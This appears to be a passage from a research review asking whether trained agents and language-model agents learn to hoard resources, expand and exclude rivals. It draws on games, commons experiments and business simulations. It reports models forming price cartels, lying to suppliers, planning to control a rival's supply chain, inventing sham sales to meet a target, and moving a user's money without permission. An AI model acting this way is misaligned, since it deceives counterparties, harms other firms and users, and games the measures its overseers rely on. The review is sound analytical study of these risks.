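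Such a comparison would have to account for the order of the agent's training tasks. An untrained agent almost never captures a distant general by chance, so Straka and colleagues started with the two generals only 2 to 6 cells apart and widened the gap in stages to between 17 and 28 cells. When the generals are close, a player has little time to benefit from land, so attacking immediately is probably the best plan. If the agent favored attacking early in training and expanding later, the order of tasks alone could explain the change.

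In some other games, the objective is to expand. Lux AI is a series of programming contests in which teams of agents compete for resources on a map. *Emergent collective intelligence from massive-agent cooperation and competition* (2023) uses a version where a team builds cities and can grow to 1,000 agents on a map of 1,024 squares. *Centralized control for multi-agent RL in a complex Real-Time-Strategy game* (2023) uses the second season, in which factories grow lichen. If both players still have factories after 1,000 turns, the one with more lichen wins.

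An agent that covers the map with lichen is maximising its score, so this behaviour gives little evidence about whether it would expand for any other purpose. The researchers also placed the starting factories by a fixed rule, based on nearby resources and enemy positions, so the agent did not learn to make the game's first and most obvious claim on territory.

### Growing at a rival's expense

The idea that growth replaced aggression is more convincing if aggression means trying to end the game early than if it means excluding an opponent from resources. This is because, in a contest with one winner, an agent benefits as much from a weaker opponent as from its own growth.

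The shaped reward in Generals.io includes a land score that depends on the logarithm of the agent's land divided by the opponent's. If both players own 50 cells, taking an empty cell changes the ratio to 51:50, while taking one from the opponent changes it to 51:49 and raises the score by about twice as much. Straka and Schmid describe how their agent turned small leads into large ones by taking enemy land shortly before it produced new units.

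OpenAI Five's reward also subtracted the opposing team's average reward. A team therefore gained as much by preventing each enemy hero from earning 100 gold as by earning 100 gold for each of its own heroes. Killing an enemy hero brought in so much gold and experience that Berner and colleagues deducted 0.6 points per kill to limit the total reward for a kill. In the 2018 version, the agents repeatedly gave up their own safest part of the map to control their opponents' safest part.

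Fighting brings even larger gains in the free-for-all version of Generals.io, where several players compete and the last one left wins. A player who captures a general takes all of the loser's land and half of the loser's army, so a successful attack can double a player's territory in one turn, far faster than any peaceful expansion. Straka and colleagues have built a simulator for this version, but so far they have trained agents only for two-player games.

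## Small controlled experiments with trained agents

Nobody can compute the best policy for StarCraft or Dota 2, and the developers of AlphaStar and OpenAI Five changed many things at once. In a few smaller environments, researchers know the exact solution and can measure how far a trained agent departs from it. In others, they can change one rule, train new agents and compare the results.

### Learning to save from nothing

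In *Learning from zero*, Shi (2022) trained an RL agent in the kind of growth model that QuantEcon's lecture describes, where the best policy is to always save the same share of output. In each period, the agent chooses what share of its goods to consume, and the rest becomes capital. Output again depends on capital to the power of 0.4, and the discount factor is 0.99, so the best share to save is 39.6%.

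The agent starts with no information about the reward formula, how much its capital will produce or the pattern of the shocks. One neural network, the actor, takes the quantity of goods and outputs a share to consume. A second, the critic, estimates the total discounted reward that will follow from a given choice. The agent stores each period's goods, choice and reward, and the next period's goods.

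Training draws random batches from this memory. It moves the critic's estimate for each choice towards the reward the agent received plus the discounted estimate for the next period. It then adjusts the actor towards shares that the critic rates more highly. The agent has to learn from these updates that consuming less now always lowers the immediate reward but can raise later rewards by more.

An agent must try unfamiliar choices to find good ones, so Shi added random noise to the actor's output. The noise began at full strength and fell to a minimum above zero. Shi compared three agents that differed only in how much they explored. After the same amount of training, the agent that explored a moderate amount had a saving rule very close to the exact one. The agent that explored least consumed almost everything, and the one that explored most invested nearly everything.

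Both mistakes greatly reduce consumption. In a version without shocks, an agent that always saved 5% would eventually consume about 40% as much as under the exact rule, and one that always saved 95% would consume only about 15% as much. The agent that invested nearly everything had failed to find the best policy. An observer might take it for a hoarder, but the reward gave it no reason to hoard. Shi reports only one agent at each noise level and doesn't establish why more noise led to too much investment instead of too little.

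Shi also changed the economy while the agents were still learning. In one test, productivity jumped to about 18 times its usual level for one period. Consumption rose and soon returned to normal, though the agent that explored least reacted later and more weakly. In another test, shocks began to persist from one period to the next, which also raised average productivity. All three agents changed their consumption permanently in response.

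But the exact rule saves 39.6% at every level of productivity, so neither change affected the best share to save. To test whether agents respond to the incentive to invest, Shi would have had to vary the discount factor or the exponent 0.4, which determines how quickly returns diminish.

A trained agent's saving can also depend on its past unemployment. Kaplowitz (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning and Consumption-Savings Behavior*, simulated households that began with the exact solution and kept learning from their own experience for 50 quarters. Households with more past unemployment consumed less than others with the same current assets and income. The exact solution depends only on current assets and income, so these households had learned to save too much. Differences in returns can't explain this, because savings earned the same fixed return for every household. In longer simulations,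 the households appeared to drift back towards the exact solution.

### Apples that grow back

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) trained agents in a grid world where apples grow. An agent earns 1 point for each apple it collects. The chance that an empty cell grows a new apple depends on how many apples remain within two cells of it.

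| Apples left nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | Never regrows |
| 1 or 2 | 1% | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 10% | 10 steps |

Apples help produce more apples until they fill the available cells. A patch that loses its last apple stays bare for the rest of the 1,000-step episode.

Suppose an isolated patch has five cells in the shape of a plus sign, all close enough together that an apple in any cell affects regrowth in the others. An agent that eats all five apples gets 5 points and destroys the patch. If it eats two and then always leaves three, each of the two empty cells has a 5% chance of regrowing per step. The agent then gets one apple every ten steps on average, or about 100 over the episode. If it always leaves only two, the patch yields about one apple every 33 steps.

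In this world an agent invests by leaving apples on the trees, because an apple stops contributing to growth as soon as an agent collects it. The simulated firm, by contrast, had to acquire coins before it could invest them. Compounding therefore rewards restraint here, and stripping the patch is equivalent to spending all the firm's coins at step 1.

The discount factor matters here as it did for the firm. If the agent eats the last three apples in the patch immediately, it gets about 3 points. If it leaves them, they yield a tenth of an apple per step, which is worth about 10 points at γ = 0.99, the value Perolat and colleagues normally used, but about 1 point at γ = 0.9. If a rival will eat whatever the agent leaves, the agent gains nothing by leaving the apples at any γ.

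Perolat and colleagues first trained a lone agent on a small map. It learned a nearly optimal policy, harvesting apples without exhausting them. When they trained several agents together on a larger map, each learning only from its own reward, training went through three phases.

For about 900 episodes, apples stayed plentiful. The agents first wandered at random, then gradually learned to walk to the densest areas. A second phase began around episode 900, when the agents had become so good at collecting apples that the supply had no time to recover. At the height of this phase, they had stripped the map by about halfway through each episode. At the lowest point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had acted at random.

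The third phase began around episode 1,500, when the agents learned to attack. Each agent can fire a beam that removes anyone it hits from the game for 25 steps. A hit gives neither agent a reward or penalty, and firing takes time the attacker could have spent collecting apples. In the first phase, the agents had quickly learned not to fire. Once apples were scarce, they learned that removing a rival left more for themselves, and they later fired even when apples were more plentiful.

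Harvests then recovered to slightly above their original level. With some agents out of the game at any moment, the apples had time to regrow. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents often still exhausted the apples even late in training.

The lone agent learned restraint under the same regrowth rule, so compounding growth alone does not explain why the agents in the second phase took everything at once. They did so because none of them could benefit from what it left behind.

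### Guarding a territory

In another experiment, Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of twelve agents. This agent learned to hold a small territory, drive the others out and harvest the apples inside without exhausting them. The other eleven agents generally stripped the rest of the map, and they collected fewer apples than the agent with the beam. Keeping the others out had made it worthwhile for that agent to leave some apples unpicked so that more would grow.

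Perolat and colleagues then gave all twelve agents the beam and used walls to divide the map into regions. When each region had a single entrance, the first agent to learn to keep others out could take by far the largest share of the apples. When the regions had more entrances or no walls, the first agent to learn this had no such advantage.

On one of the maps with single entrances, the apples in one corner were closer together and so regrew faster. The other agents never caught up with the early leader on that map, whereas the early leader's advantage was temporary on the map with equal regions. Faster regrowth may have made an early claim more durable. But the fast corner was also the best territory on the map, so the lasting advantage may have come only from holding the best site.

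But agents can learn to exclude rivals without compounding. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained pairs of agents in a game called Gathering. Each apple returns after a fixed delay (25 steps in the version in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, 2026), regardless of how many others remain, so an agent gains nothing by leaving one uneaten. An agent can remove a rival for a set time by hitting it twice with a beam.

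Leibo and colleagues varied how long apples took to return and how long a rival stayed away after being hit, and measured how often the trained agents fired. Agents became highly aggressive when apples were scarce or removals were long, and less so when apples were abundant or removals were short. These differences appeared early in training, and when further training changed the firing rate, it almost always increased it.

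Agents with a higher discount factor also fired more. An attack takes time immediately, while its benefit, a period alone with the apples, comes later. But even far-sighted agents did not learn to attack when apples returned faster than an agent could collect them, because a rival did not reduce how many they could collect.

Larger neural networks made agents more aggressive too. Leibo and colleagues explain that aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than collecting apples. A small or briefly trained agent may therefore seem peaceful only because it hasn't learned to attack.

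Scarcity and a long horizon are therefore enough to teach agents to exclude others. The game with growing apples gives them another reason, since an agent can benefit from leaving apples only if it keeps others away from them. But the two games also differ in their maps and numbers of agents, so comparing them can't measure how much the apples' growth adds to exclusion.

### The shared orchard with language models

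Later researchers have reused the growth rule. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) describes a version with separate patches of apples, in which a hit removes an agent for 50 steps. It also treats attacks as a way to have fewer agents competing for the apples.

*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models in another version, without training them in it. Five copies of the same model shared six patches of apples for five trials of up to 400 steps each. The agents couldn't talk to each other, but each kept its own notes from one trial to the next.

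Every team ate the last apple before the end of each trial. Most did so early and earned little more than a simple program that ate apples as soon as it could. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 kept their orchards productive for much longer because they worked out that they should wait for apples to regrow. Their orchards lasted longest in the second trial, and then their restraint weakened. From the third trial on, almost all of these agents concluded that others would strip the patches anyway. One wrote, "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays; eat the good ones before rivals do".

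When a single Opus 5.5 agent shared the orchard with four other models, it soon stopped leaving apples to regrow, and the orchard ran out as quickly as it did for teams of the other models. Opus 5.5 had learned that waiting could increase the harvest, so it changed its policy in response to its rivals. Perolat and colleagues found a similar response in simpler agents. Guo and colleagues tested each model on only three randomly chosen sets of rules, so the exact ranking of the models is uncertain.

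### Points and power in text games

The MACHIAVELLI benchmark tests agents in 134 story-based text games, where power can take many forms. Pan and co-workers introduced it in 2023, and Pan (2026) presents it again in the dissertation *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*. In each game, the player reads a scene, picks an action from a list and earns points for achievements such as exposing a plot or getting married.

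The language model GPT-4 labelled more than half a million scenes. Four of the labels record whether the player exerted physical power, used economic power, affected other characters' wellbeing or exercised social influence. An agent's power score is

average over runs of (physical + economic + wellbeing + social)

where each term counts the scenes in which the player exercised that kind of power. The scores below are percentages of those of an agent that acts at random. The RL agents trained on the games, whereas GPT-4 received only a prompt listing the achievements to aim for.

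| Agent | Share of possible points | All power | Economic power | Ethical violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 18.0% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| RL | 35.2% | 108 | 107 | 108 |
| RL with steering | 33.3% | 106 | 110 | 106 |
| GPT-4 | 27.4% | 99 | 100 | 90 |
| GPT-4 with an ethical prompt | 24.7% | 96 | 92 | 82 |

The trained RL agent earned nearly twice as many points as the random agent, but its power score was only 8% higher. GPT-4 earned about one and a half times as many points as the random agent without exercising more power. Success in these games therefore doesn't depend heavily on exercising power. By Pan's classification, about 77% of the available points come from achievements that don't conflict with moral behaviour.

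To steer the RL agent, Pan and co-workers trained a smaller language model to recognise harmful or power-seeking actions. Whenever this model's harm estimate for an action passed a threshold, they subtracted a penalty from the value the agent assigned to that action. Steering reduced the agent's points by about 5% but its overall power score only from 108 to 106, and its economic power rose. Telling GPT-4 to behave ethically reduced its points by about 10%, and reduced both its economic power and its ethical violations by 8 percentage points.

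The gap between the RL agent and random play may be larger here than in text games generally. Pan and co-workers chose the 30 test games because reward-trained agents behaved badly in them. The power score also isn't divided by story length, so an agent whose character survives longer has more chances to exercise power.

More importantly, the score doesn't measure what an agent owns. A character who accumulates a fortune may score lower than one who spends it to influence others. Pan considered measuring resources directly but found this difficult because their value depends on how they combine. A nuclear warhead and its launch codes, for example, are far more powerful together than separately. The games also don't share a growth rule, so the results can't show whether compounding makes agents acquire more.

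Another chapter of Pan's dissertation shows that a model may take resources without training on the task. In a simulated banking task, a language model tried to pay a bill but got an error because the account had too little money. It then moved money from other accounts without the user's permission. Across a wider set of simulated tasks, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 took more unsafe actions as they tried to get around more errors. So if a trained agent takes resources, its training may not be the cause.

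### Agents rewarded for control

Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, trained agents to maximise control over their environment. They measured control by empowerment, which depends on how many distinguishable futures an agent can bring about from its present state. In their version, an agent has a repertoire of skills, each of which is a way of acting over many steps:

empowerment(s) = maximum of I(Z; S₊ | s)

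Z is a skill chosen at random in state s, and S₊ is a later state. I is the mutual information between them, which is the number of bits of information the later state gives about which skill the agent chose. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could carry out its skills. An agent with eight skills has an empowerment of 3 bits if each skill leads to a clearly different result, and zero if they all lead to the same result.

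This resembles Turner and colleagues' POWER, but POWER averages over many goals, whereas Ji and colleagues gave the agent the single goal of empowerment. Their method trains two policies together. One moves the agent to a state with high estimated empowerment, and the other carries out a skill from there.

Ji and colleagues tested the method in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft. Without any reward from the game, the agent gathered wood and saplings, built a crafting table and made tools. It also learned to avoid and kill enemies, and early in training it built a shelter out of plants and crafting tables. After a billion training steps, it completed 7 to 8 of the game's 22 achievements per episode, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier agents that also explored without game rewards.

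This is a clear case of an agent that gathers resources early and uses them later. But Ji and colleagues defined empowerment in Crafter only over the agent's inventory, partly because an agent that sought control over its health might learn skills for harming itself. The agent could therefore raise its reward only by becoming able to change its inventory in more ways, and gathering materials is an obvious way to do that.

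In another experiment, they put a simulated four-legged robot in an arena with a ball, and the robot's behavior depended heavily on how they defined empowerment. When they defined empowerment over the full state of the robot and the ball, the robot walked to the middle of the arena, where it could go in any direction. When they defined it only over the ball's position, the robot went to the ball and kicked it in different directions.

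Crafter has something like compounding, since an agent can use wood to make a pickaxe, which gives it access to stone. But when Ji and colleagues gave an agent one point for every step it survived, it learned survival skills and no complex crafting. An agent with a different objective did learn to gather and build. Both agents had the same opportunities for growth, so the difference in objective is the likely reason they learned different behavior.

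### No test of the growth rate alone

None of these experiments varied the rate of compounding while holding everything else fixed. Leibo and colleagues changed how quickly apples returned, but in their game apples never helped to produce more apples. Perolat and colleagues raised the growth rate in only one corner of a map, which made that corner more valuable than the other regions. In Guo and colleagues' orchard, regrowth also depended on how ripe an apple was when an agent picked it. But each colour of apple had the same three regrowth levels, assigned to the stages of ripeness in a random order, so the experiment didn't compare fast-growing orchards with slow ones.

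Changing only the growth rate is hard because faster growth also makes resources more abundant, and Leibo and colleagues found that abundance alone makes agents less aggressive. A fair test would need a comparison world where apples arrive at the same average rate as in the original, but where that rate doesn't depend on how many remain. Researchers could then train agents in both worlds, alone and in groups, and record how early they take apples, how many they leave and how often they attack.

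A lone agent with γ = 0.9 should strip the patch of five apples, because the last three are worth about 3 points if it eats them and about 1 if it leaves them. If every chance of regrowth were four times as high, leaving them would be worth about 3.6 points, so the agent should take fewer apples at the start.

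## Language-model agents in simulated economies

Most language models that run simulated businesses were not trained in those simulations. They receive the rules and some starting money, then trade using whatever habits they learned in earlier training. The results can show whether current models tend to invest early, expand or shut out rivals, but not whether training with compounding returns caused those tendencies.

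Almost every simulation also tells the model to make as much money as possible, so a model that piles up money is following instructions. It is more informative when a model invests too little to do well, cheats, or keeps taking something after reaching its target.

### Working now or training for later

*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) introduces AI-Work, a simulated market for freelance work. In each of 100 rounds, the market lists 16 jobs, and every agent must either bid for jobs or train a skill and earn nothing that round.

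Training has diminishing returns, because each session closes a tenth of the gap between an agent's skill and the maximum of 1. For an agent that starts at 0.5, the first session adds 0.05 and the tenth adds less than 0.02. Reputation comes closer to compounding, because good work raises an agent's public rating, which helps it win more work. An agent with a 10% better rating can charge about 15% more and remain equally attractive to clients. But an agent can do at most three jobs per round, which limits the compounding.

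| Agent | Rounds spent training | Earnings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.9% | $727 |
| GPT-5 | 1.9% | $703 |
| GLM-4.5 | 5.6% | $649 |
| Qwen3-235B | 10.9% | $587 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.0% | $494 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 6.0% | $458 |
| Kimi K2 | 12.0% | $443 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.0% | $212 |
| Fixed rule, specialising in certain tasks | 20.8% | $375 |
| Fixed rule, bidding on the best-paid jobs | 11.1% | $284 |

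The two models that earned most hardly trained. GPT-OSS-120B succeeded by bidding low, winning jobs at an average of 55% of the client's budget. Llama 4 Maverick never trained and earned least, but Chiu and colleagues attribute its poor result to inconsistent bidding as well as inconsistent training. Among the other seven models, those that trained more tended to earn less. Chiu and colleagues don't calculate the best amount of training, so a low figure in the table doesn't prove that a model invests too little.

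A more useful comparison comes from markets where every agent was GPT-5 but the prompts differed. Agents prompted to assess their own skills, consider their rivals and plan over many rounds took 14.3% of the market on average, compared with 9.7% and 9.3% for agents with two standard prompts. When Chiu and colleagues tested the parts of that prompt separately, the planning part raised an agent's average share from 11.1% to 13.9%, and the self-assessment part raised it from 10.2% to 14.8%.

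Agents with the full prompt also trained more often, in 8.9% of ordinary rounds compared with 2.3% for agents with one of the standard prompts. GPT-5 may therefore invest too little without a reminder to plan. But the full prompt also changed how agents bid, so the extra training may not have caused the extra income.

The agents did respond to the cost of investing. Chiu and colleagues simulated recessions in which jobs became rare and paid only $1, so agents gave up almost no income by training. During these recessions, agents trained in 25.3% of rounds with the full prompt and 14.0% with the standard prompt. Agents trained less when they could see the previous round's winning prices, which led them to undercut each other, and more when clients paid for quality. The size of both effects depended on how the market calculated reputations.

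### What the best shopkeepers do first

*EcoGym* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested models in three simulations of up to a year each. In one, the agent runs a vending business and has four actions a day for researching products, ordering stock and setting prices. Its score is its net worth, which includes unsold stock. Profits can buy more stock, so returns compound until the agent stocks as much as customers will buy.

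Gemini 3 Pro finished with an average of 11,272, twice as much as Gemini 3 Flash in second place. The other seven models in the main results finished with between 933 and 2,125. Gemini 3 Pro began with a burst of product research and price changes, then settled into a steady cycle of reordering and did not keep increasing its activity once the business was running. Gemini 3 Flash often used its turns to wait.

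When Hu and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro a memory of past episodes, its final net worth rose by 68%, and a different kind of memory raised Gemini 3 Flash's by 78%. Gemini 3 Pro did worse when the shop offered more products, ending with 14,090 in the smallest version and 11,272 in the largest. A wider choice should not make a good planner poorer, because it can ignore the extra products.

Another simulation puts the agent in charge of an online content platform, which loses its users unless the agent intervenes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best by producing 643 items of middling quality, while the runner-up produced 326 better ones. Sonnet averaged 1,595 daily users, compared with 1,404 for three human experts who had practised for 15 minutes. Yet Sonnet came fourth in the vending simulation and last in the third, where agents do freelance work. If it had a general tendency to expand, we would expect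 signs of it in the vending business too.

### One vending machine for a year

The best-known test of this kind began as Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), which they presented partly as a test of whether models can acquire capital, as many scenarios of dangerous AI require. Every model tested then had some runs that failed badly, for example because it forgot its orders or misread delivery dates.

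In the current version, Vending-Bench 2, an agent starts with $500 and runs one machine in San Francisco. It finds suppliers online, bargains with them by email and pays a daily fee of $2. The fee alone would use up the starting money in 250 days, so the agent can't succeed by holding on to its cash. Some suppliers cheat or go out of business. Early profits can buy more stock, but with only one machine, extra stock probably soon adds little, and for most of the year the agent gains more from steady management than from growth.

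GPT-6 Astra has the highest average final balance in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), at $15,515. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, Claude Opus 5 $11,182, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235. According to Andon Labs' leaderboard page, the best models tend to stay equally active all year and buy their products at good prices.

Even a very capable model can buy too cautiously. Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th in a benchmark where models run a vending machine for a year, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元 in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). Its orders were too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and it bargained weakly. It also suspected that it was being tested, remembered details from a paper about the benchmark, and took a supplier's failure for a trap. Its caution may therefore reflect its beliefs about the test, and it might buy differently for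 a real shop.

Andon Labs has since tested models on real businesses in *Make Me a Million-Bench*, where they invent their own companies and compete to make the most profit. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business, and that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. One business that made two sales lost $503. The businesses had little time to earn back any investment in 77 hours, so an agent that spent nothing would presumably have won.

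### Price floors and dependent customers

In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location and can email each other. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* ("Claude Opus 5 became 'ruthless' while running a vending machine"; Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report, describes a game between Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. All three bought drinks for $1.50, and Sol proposed that nobody sell them for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14, and Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight.

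If three machines share the customers equally at $2.15, each makes a third of the sales and earns 65 cents per sale. A machine that cheats by charging a cent less earns 64 cents per sale but makes nearly all the sales. Opus matched the lower price, and Sol then asked the simulated management to punish Opus for it.

*AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) reports Opus 5's average balance of $11,182 after describing this contest. But Andon Labs gives that figure for runs in which Opus 5 had no competitors, so it is not evidence that price-fixing raised Opus 5's balance.

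Andon Labs found that Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its arena games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. Opus 5.5 also made less money than Opus 5 when running a machine alone, but its refusal to fix prices can't explain that difference because a lone agent has no one to collude with.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports the clearest plan to gain control over a rival. Claude Fable 5 planned to supply a competitor with stock, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". Andon Labs calls this power-seeking, and it fits the definition used here because control over a rival's supplies is useful for more than one sale. The quotation comes from a single run. Fable 5 also formed price cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations, though a price floor divides a market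 without excluding anyone.

Some models also lied to suppliers to get better prices. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the resulting amounts. GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 invented competing offers. Lying was not necessary for success, since GPT-6 Astra had the highest score and Andon Labs counted no lies by it.

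### False sales in a coffee market

*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori et al., 2026) simulates a supply chain with two farms, two roasting firms and two retailers, each run by a language model. Every firm starts with $7,000 and tries to maximise its net income over 90 days. The model under test runs one roaster, and copies of Claude Sonnet 5.5 run the other five firms.

A roaster can reinvest its income in beans, but its storage and roasting capacity are limited. It can buy one capacity upgrade, which pays off only if it buys early and can sell the extra coffee. Roasted beans spoil after 21 days, so a roaster that overstocks loses money.

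Claude Sonnet 5.5 made an average profit of $15,925, followed by GPT-6 Astra with $14,369 and Claude Opus 5.5 with $5,577. Opus had slightly higher revenue than Sonnet, but kept only 24% of it after paying for the goods it sold, compared with 52% for Sonnet. Sonnet bargained the farms down to about $4 per kilogram of beans, while other models paid $5 to $7. Sugiura and colleagues point out that much of Sonnet's advantage was therefore money the farms lost rather than new value.

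Three of the eight models earned less than a simple rule-based program. Even Sonnet reached only about half of an optimistic estimate of what was possible. In these runs, no tested model traded with or messaged the rival roaster, and Sugiura and colleagues observed no misconduct.

They then shortened the simulation to 30 days and told both roasters to reach $20,000 in revenue or face replacement. The instructions added that profit was irrelevant and that the agent was free to choose how to reach the target. GPT-6 Astra quickly proposed to its rival that each firm sell the other 30 kilograms of roasted coffee at $1,000 per kilogram, about 60 times the market price. Payment would be due in 90 days, long after the simulation ended. Each firm would record $30,000 in revenue without gaining anything.

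A second version set a target of $8,000 in net income. The same trick works if the accounts value goods at the price the firm paid. The firm records its own inflated sale as profit, while the overpriced goods it buys in return count as an asset until it sells them. The trick largely fails if the accounts reduce unsold stock to its market value at the end. The table shows how many of three runs included such trades between two roasters, one of them run by GPT-6 Astra.

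| Model running the other roaster | Revenue target | Income target, stock at purchase price | Income target, stock at market value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Sonnet had the same target but refused to make the sales because they would have had no economic substance. One sentence in the prompt, either warning of an audit or forbidding fraud, stopped the inflated trades.

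The false sales are a poor example of resource grabbing. In one run, a GPT-6 Astra firm bought a kilogram of beans for $12,000, then turned away real orders from retailers because roasting those beans would have made their cost count against its income. This suggests that the model was pursuing the measure in its instructions, even when this conflicted with acquiring anything useful.

### Regrowing stocks and fixed targets

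A model that makes money when told to maximise profit might still stop when it has enough of something. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested this in *BioBlue* with very simple 100-step tasks. The model reads a few numbers describing the current situation, chooses how much to consume, and then sees the reward.

In one task, the model harvests a stock that regrows. In others, it must keep one or two quantities near a target, and the reward falls if a quantity is too high or too low. The last task offers two goods with diminishing returns and limits the total the model can take, so the model should divide its consumption. For example, if the reward for each good were the square root of the amount taken and the limit were ten units, taking five of each would earn about 4.5 points, while taking ten of one would earn only 3.2.

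In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta describe how two models managed a regrowing resource. One let the resource reach its maximum and then consumed too little. The other consumed enough to slow the regrowth but never used up the resource. Both models could generally keep a single quantity near its target.

The models did much worse when they had to keep two quantities on target. After a period of success, a model would often push one far past its target, and sometimes it stopped correcting the other. In one case, the model consumed more at every step than at the one before. When the task offered two goods with diminishing returns, both models often took only one. A hint about balancing the two greatly improved their results, though some runs still failed.

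Pihlakas and colleagues compare these failures to a runaway optimiser, a system that maximises one thing without limit. But the tasks' rewards penalised such behaviour, so the models were failing to maximise their reward. Pihlakas and colleagues suggest that RL may teach models to maximise without limit by default, and that models under strain may revert to this. This explanation is weak as it stands, because RL with a concave reward would teach an agent to balance the two goods.

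The experiment was also small. The researchers did most of the work at a hackathon in early 2025, with two small models that are now out of date and ten trials per task. Some trials succeeded to the end. A later abstract of *BioBlue* adds the hypothesis that models increasingly copy the pattern of their own recent actions and lose track of the instructions, but it does not explain why this should happen only when there are several objectives.

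Other old models harvested a regrowing stock more aggressively when they had to share it. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), groups of agents fished from the same lake for up to 12 months. All seven open-weight models from the Llama and Mistral families exhausted the fish in the first month, and their agents caught an average of 20 tons each out of a possible 120. Newer models can do better, at least for a while, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in the shared apple orchard.

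### Poor planning, imitation or a drive to maximise

Poor planning explains much of the difference in earnings. Memory and prompts that encourage planning made agents richer without changing their goal. The models that ran the simulated produce wholesaler bought too little, and frontier models judging positions in Freeciv usually preferred the one with the higher current score to the one with better long-term prospects. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog similarly reports that when frontier models fail at difficult tasks requiring long reasoning or many actions, their errors tend to be incoherent rather than consistently directed at another goal.

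Incompetence doesn't explain cartels or false sales, though. GPT-6 Astra understood the accounting rules well enough to exploit them. Models may have learned these methods from human writing about business, where firms bluff suppliers, fix prices and inflate revenue. A model told to manage a company could imitate such firms. But Opus 5 joined cartels in every arena game and Opus 5.5 joined none, although both were presumably trained on much the same books and news. That difference more likely comes from the later stages of training, when developers shape a model's conduct.

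Models can also imitate recent actions in the same task. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent models managed a simulated stock portfolio and generally kept to their goal of maximising profit, but some strayed from it when they took over from a weaker model that had already strayed. This supports the idea that a history of actions can override instructions, as Pihlakas and colleagues suspect. However, the imitation here led models away from maximising profit, so it doesn't always favour accumulation.

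A learned drive to maximise would be the most worrying explanation, but these tests give it the least support. Models often bought too little, and the roasters in CoffeeBench turned away paying customers, which a strong general drive to acquire resources should have prevented. The best evidence for such a drive is the two-quantity tasks in BioBlue, but they involve two weak models that handled a single target well. Fable 5's plan to control a competitor's supplies is more troubling because the model was capable and the plan made sense, but this plan, too, served an instruction to make money.

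A simple change to the vending simulation would test more directly for a drive to accumulate. Researchers could tell the agent that the owner needs $2,000 by the end of the year and has no use for more. An agent that only follows instructions should slow down or stop once it can safely meet the target, while one with a strong drive to accumulate would keep ordering stock and pressing suppliers for lower prices.

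## Whether the habit carries over to other situations

No published experiment appears to have trained an agent with RL in a growth or strategy game and then measured how much it acquires in other situations, which would directly test whether the habit carries over. Some studies move trained agents into new situations but don't measure acquisition, and others measure resource grabbing only in the game where the agents were trained.

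### Three ways to persist

Suppose an agent has trained on the 100-coin firm, where the best policy invests everything until the last step. It could have learned this policy in at least three forms:

- a fixed habit of investing every coin until the last step, whatever investing brings
- a value placed on coins themselves, which leads the agent to get and keep coins by any means it knows
- reasoning that estimates what an investment will return, and invests only where this beats spending

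All three agents could earn the same reward in training, but they behave differently in a firm with flat returns, where each invested coin comes back as exactly one coin. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, spending the 100 coins immediately earns 100 points, while holding them until step 100 earns about 37. The reasoning agent spends at once, and the other two wait. Two further tests distinguish the habit from the value.

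| Test firm | Fixed habit | Value on coins | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invested coin returns 1 coin | Invests until the end | Holds its coins | Spends at once |
| An invested coin returns 0.9 coins, and an idle coin stays 1 coin | Invests until almost nothing is left | Leaves its coins idle | Spends at once |
| A new action buys an extra coin for 2 points of reward | Ignores the new action | Buys coins, if it values them enough | Never buys, since a coin earns only 1 point |

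How developers score the task affects which form of the habit can survive training. An agent that valued only coins would never spend them, so it would score zero in the original firm and training would select against it. If the score is the final bank balance, as in Vending-Bench 2, the same agent values exactly what training rewards.

A reasoning agent can also fail the first test by mistake. If every investment it has ever made grew by 5%, it may expect the new firm to work the same way. A fair test would therefore let the agent see a few flat returns first and count only what it does afterward.

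### Does reward become the agent's goal?

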